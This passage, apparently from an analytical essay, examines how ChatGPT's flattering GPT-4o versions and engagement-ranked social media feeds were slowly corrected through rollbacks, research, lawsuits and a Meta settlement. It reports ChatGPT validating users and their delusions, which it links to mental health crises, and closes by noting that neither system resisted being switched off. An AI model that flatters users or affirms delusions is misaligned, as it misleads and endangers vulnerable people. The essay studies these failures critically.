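OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was itself too flattering. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor. GPT-5 replaced it as the default on 7 August, about 100 days after the rollback. The milder flattery therefore lasted about 25 times as long as HH's blatant flattery, not counting the month GG was in use before HH.

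There had been signs of trouble since March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for signs of distress in conversations. Many affected users could not report a fault because they believed what ChatGPT told them, as the experiments on users' preference for flattery would suggest.

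The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters found these cases one at a time, so they are weak evidence of how common such harm was. The April update, HH, can't explain all of the harm, because Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, died by suicide two weeks before it came out.

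OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This figure shows how many vulnerable people a small change in the model's manner could affect. It doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of these users would have been ill whatever it wrote.

GPT-5 was a real correction. It validated users less and pushed back against delusions. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University judged it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. But some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with it, paying customers protested so strongly that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o,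 along with other legacy models*.

Competition then began to work against the repair. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and customers could soon choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

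OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. They protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It probably lost little by doing so, because losing all of them would have reduced daily use by only a fiftieth of the increase sought in the October memo. The model also stayed available to software developers.

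OpenAI said that what people liked about GPT-4o, including its warmth, had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So users' preferences continued to influence the model's personality after the scandal. This doesn't mean that the newer models were sycophantic, because a warm answer can still be honest.

It is fair to say that from April to August 2025 OpenAI caught the blatant form of flattery while a milder form stayed profitable, though there is some doubt about "profitable". The updates that made ChatGPT more flattering also increased its use, but OpenAI kept GG partly for its other abilities, and outsiders don't know how much money the flattery earned. From August the record is mixed. OpenAI would not have released GPT-5 in that form if it cared only about return visits, but it brought GPT-4o back a day later, which it probably would not have done if it cared only about users' welfare.

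Lawsuits may yet change the incentive. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints in two days. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but they also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to increase engagement and make users dependent.

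These are allegations, and in December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. But they have evidence that people harmed by a product often lack, because a chatbot leaves a written record. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of a 15-year-old who died says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Such a record shows what the boy read, but a court still has to decide how far that contributed to his death.

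### Feeds ranked by engagement

A social media company can't easily measure which posts its users would value on reflection, so it predicts which ones they will react to. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a post for at least two minutes. Engagement is a proxy for the goal of a feed that people find worthwhile.

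In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user first and the ten newest posts from the accounts that user followed. The users then judged all the posts in random order. For each post, they said what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

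The posts chosen by the ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random post from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random one from the other feed about 63% of the time. The ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 standard deviations each), and made readers think worse of that side.

Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranking was therefore a proxy failure for political posts. The feed as a whole is a less clear case, since people stayed longer and also liked the posts slightly better.

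The obvious fix is to rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's posts this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But hostility fell almost entirely because posts attacking the reader's own side disappeared, while posts attacking the other side remained about as common as before. Another version, which favored the less hostile post when two were equally popular, avoided much of this problem. These feeds each drew on only about 20 posts per person, so a company choosing from thousands might get different results.

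### What the companies knew

Ordinary users could see part of the failure. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults thought that social media amplified hostile and emotional posts but should not. Users could hardly tell whether the feed had changed their own mood or opinions, because they couldn't know what they would have felt or thought with a different feed.

Companies could learn more by changing the feed for some users and comparing them with the rest. In January 2018 Facebook tried to repair the proxy by changing its ranking to favour "meaningful" interactions between people over passive viewing, but posts could also easily win comments and shares by provoking outrage. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's own researchers had warned of this, and that Mark Zuckerberg had resisted some proposed changes that would have reduced engagement.

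From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In September 2020 the company made another repair, cutting the weight of the angry face to zero. According to internal documents that The Washington Post described, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and used Facebook as much as before. The third condition had held all along here, but Facebook still took about three years to make the change, partly because people there had expected it to have a drawback.

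Facebook, which owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in 2021, reported in an internal 2019 presentation that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. After the slide became public in 2021, the company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for many other difficulties, more of the teenagers surveyed said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both the slide and the reply relied on teenagers' own opinions of how Instagram affected them, which are weak evidence in either direction. Outsiders couldn't check further because the company held the data.

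### How much harm the feeds caused

Missing data is only part of the dispute over harm. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their hostility towards the other political side did not measurably change. This study tests lasting effects better than the one by Milli and colleagues, which asked people how they felt immediately after reading each post.

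Milli and colleagues point out, though, that an experiment changing the feed for a few users can't detect an effect on what other people write. If ranking by engagement leads politicians and newspapers to write angrier posts, everybody sees those posts, including people with chronological feeds.

Researchers also disagree about how social media affects teenagers' mental health. In a large analysis in 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Braghieri and colleagues found a clearer effect in 2022. They compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. But Facebook did not rank its feed by popularity in those years, so this is evidence of harm from social media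 but not from the proxy.

A small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. If a feed lowered well-being by one standard deviation in one teenager in a hundred and didn't affect the others, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, which most studies would miss. Among 20 million teenagers, 200,000 would be harmed. This calculation is hypothetical and isn't evidence that any teenagers are harmed this way.

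Courts face the same difficulty in individual cases. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a 2026 argument over whether jurors should hear about alleged violence in the homes of teenagers suing social media companies. The companies have an interest in other explanations for a teenager's distress, but some of those explanations may be right.

### From ranking to a court order

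Engagement brings in advertising revenue, so a company that makes its feed less engaging may lose money. For years, companies that left their feeds unchanged faced no comparable loss from outside pressure. The table covers Facebook and Instagram, the best documented cases.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook starts to order its feed by popularity | 2009 | |
| Internal research links Instagram to teenagers' body image problems | 2019 | 10 years |
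| Newspapers publish the internal research | 2021 | 2 years |
| A group of states sues Meta | 2023 | 2 years |
| Juries find against Meta | March 2026 | about 2½ years |
| A judge signs limits on teenagers' use | August 2026 | 5 months |

The whole process took about 17 years, including seven after the internal research. By the earlier delay calculation, a harm that doubled every year would have grown 128-fold in those seven.

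The first jury verdict came in New Mexico, where jurors set a $375 million penalty for failing to protect children from online predators (Claims Journal, 2026). That case was mostly about who could contact children, and less about ranking. A Los Angeles case decided the same month was closer to the proxy. A young woman said the design of Meta's and YouTube's apps had made her addicted as a child, and the jury found both companies negligent.

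In August, during the second week of a trial in California, Meta settled with nearly all the states without admitting wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion, plus more than $1 billion for Texas. Teenagers would generally get no more than two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m.

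Meta pays over ten years, so the main agreement costs it at most about $1.7 billion a year. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) compares this to a small tax. A charge of that size would not make a company give up a feature that raised its revenue by more than 1%. The limits matter more than the money, because Meta can't pay to avoid them.

Another problem is that a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the settlement addresses this by making about $5 billion of Meta's payment depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar duties, through a settlement, a law or a verified voluntary commitment. If they do, Meta also has to tighten its own limits. A new app could undo the arrangement if it gained at least five million teenage users who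 spent half an hour a day on it for four months.

Within hours Meta published a letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join, even though it would cost Meta billions more if they agreed. That makes sense if Meta expected to lose even more as the only company with limits, which is the situation in the two-firm game. The letter also brought Meta publicity at little expense, and Rossini sees the settlement partly as a way to constrain Meta's competitors.

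The settlement barely changes Meta's use of engagement as a proxy. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, but Meta can still rank by engagement for adults and for teenagers who don't switch. The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but most of the auditor's recommendations will not be binding, and the public will probably not see its reports. New Mexico's attorney general said the deal was weaker than what his state had won alone (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

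Legislators have mostly limited who sees the feeds or let people opt out of them. Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Since 2023, the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use personal profiles. Neither rule stops a company from ranking by engagement for everyone else. Carl Shulman predicted that people with well-aligned AI would quickly undo this kind of manipulation, but so far people have limited teenagers' exposure to it without undoing it.

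### The six conditions compared

The flattery that remained after April 2025 has its own column in the table because it did much worse than the update OpenAI withdrew.

| Condition | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Milder flattery, from March 2025 | Feeds ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice | Yes, within two days | Slowly, since many users liked it | Partly: they saw angry posts but could not trace the effects |
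| Someone can check | Yes, and some experts objected before release | Yes, once OpenAI looked for it | Partly: companies held the data, and researchers still disagree |
| Someone with power gains by fixing it | Yes, because of public ridicule | Doubtful, until lawsuits raised the cost | Rarely, until lawsuits raised the cost |
| Those willing can act together | Not needed | Not fully: competition pulled the other way by October 2025 | Not yet: part of the settlement depends on rivals |
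| The fix reaches the cause | Partly: it removed the update but restored a flattering version | Partly: GPT-5 flattered less, but users still influenced its successors | Mostly not: ranking by engagement continues |
| People can still change course | Yes, after four days | Yes, after several months | Yes, after about 17 years |

Correction took from months to many years where many users liked the result and the harm was hard to trace, and lawyers did much of the correcting. A critic of the slow failure story can still point out that the correction happened, though a pessimist can answer that Meta still uses its main proxy.

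But neither case shows what happens when people can no longer switch a system off, because in both they kept that power throughout. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an older model. Meta could switch every feed to chronological order with a software change, and would lose money but still be able to run the company. Neither system did anything to prevent its own removal. The only resistance to retiring GPT-4o came from people who had grown attached to it, and their objections kept it available for six more months.
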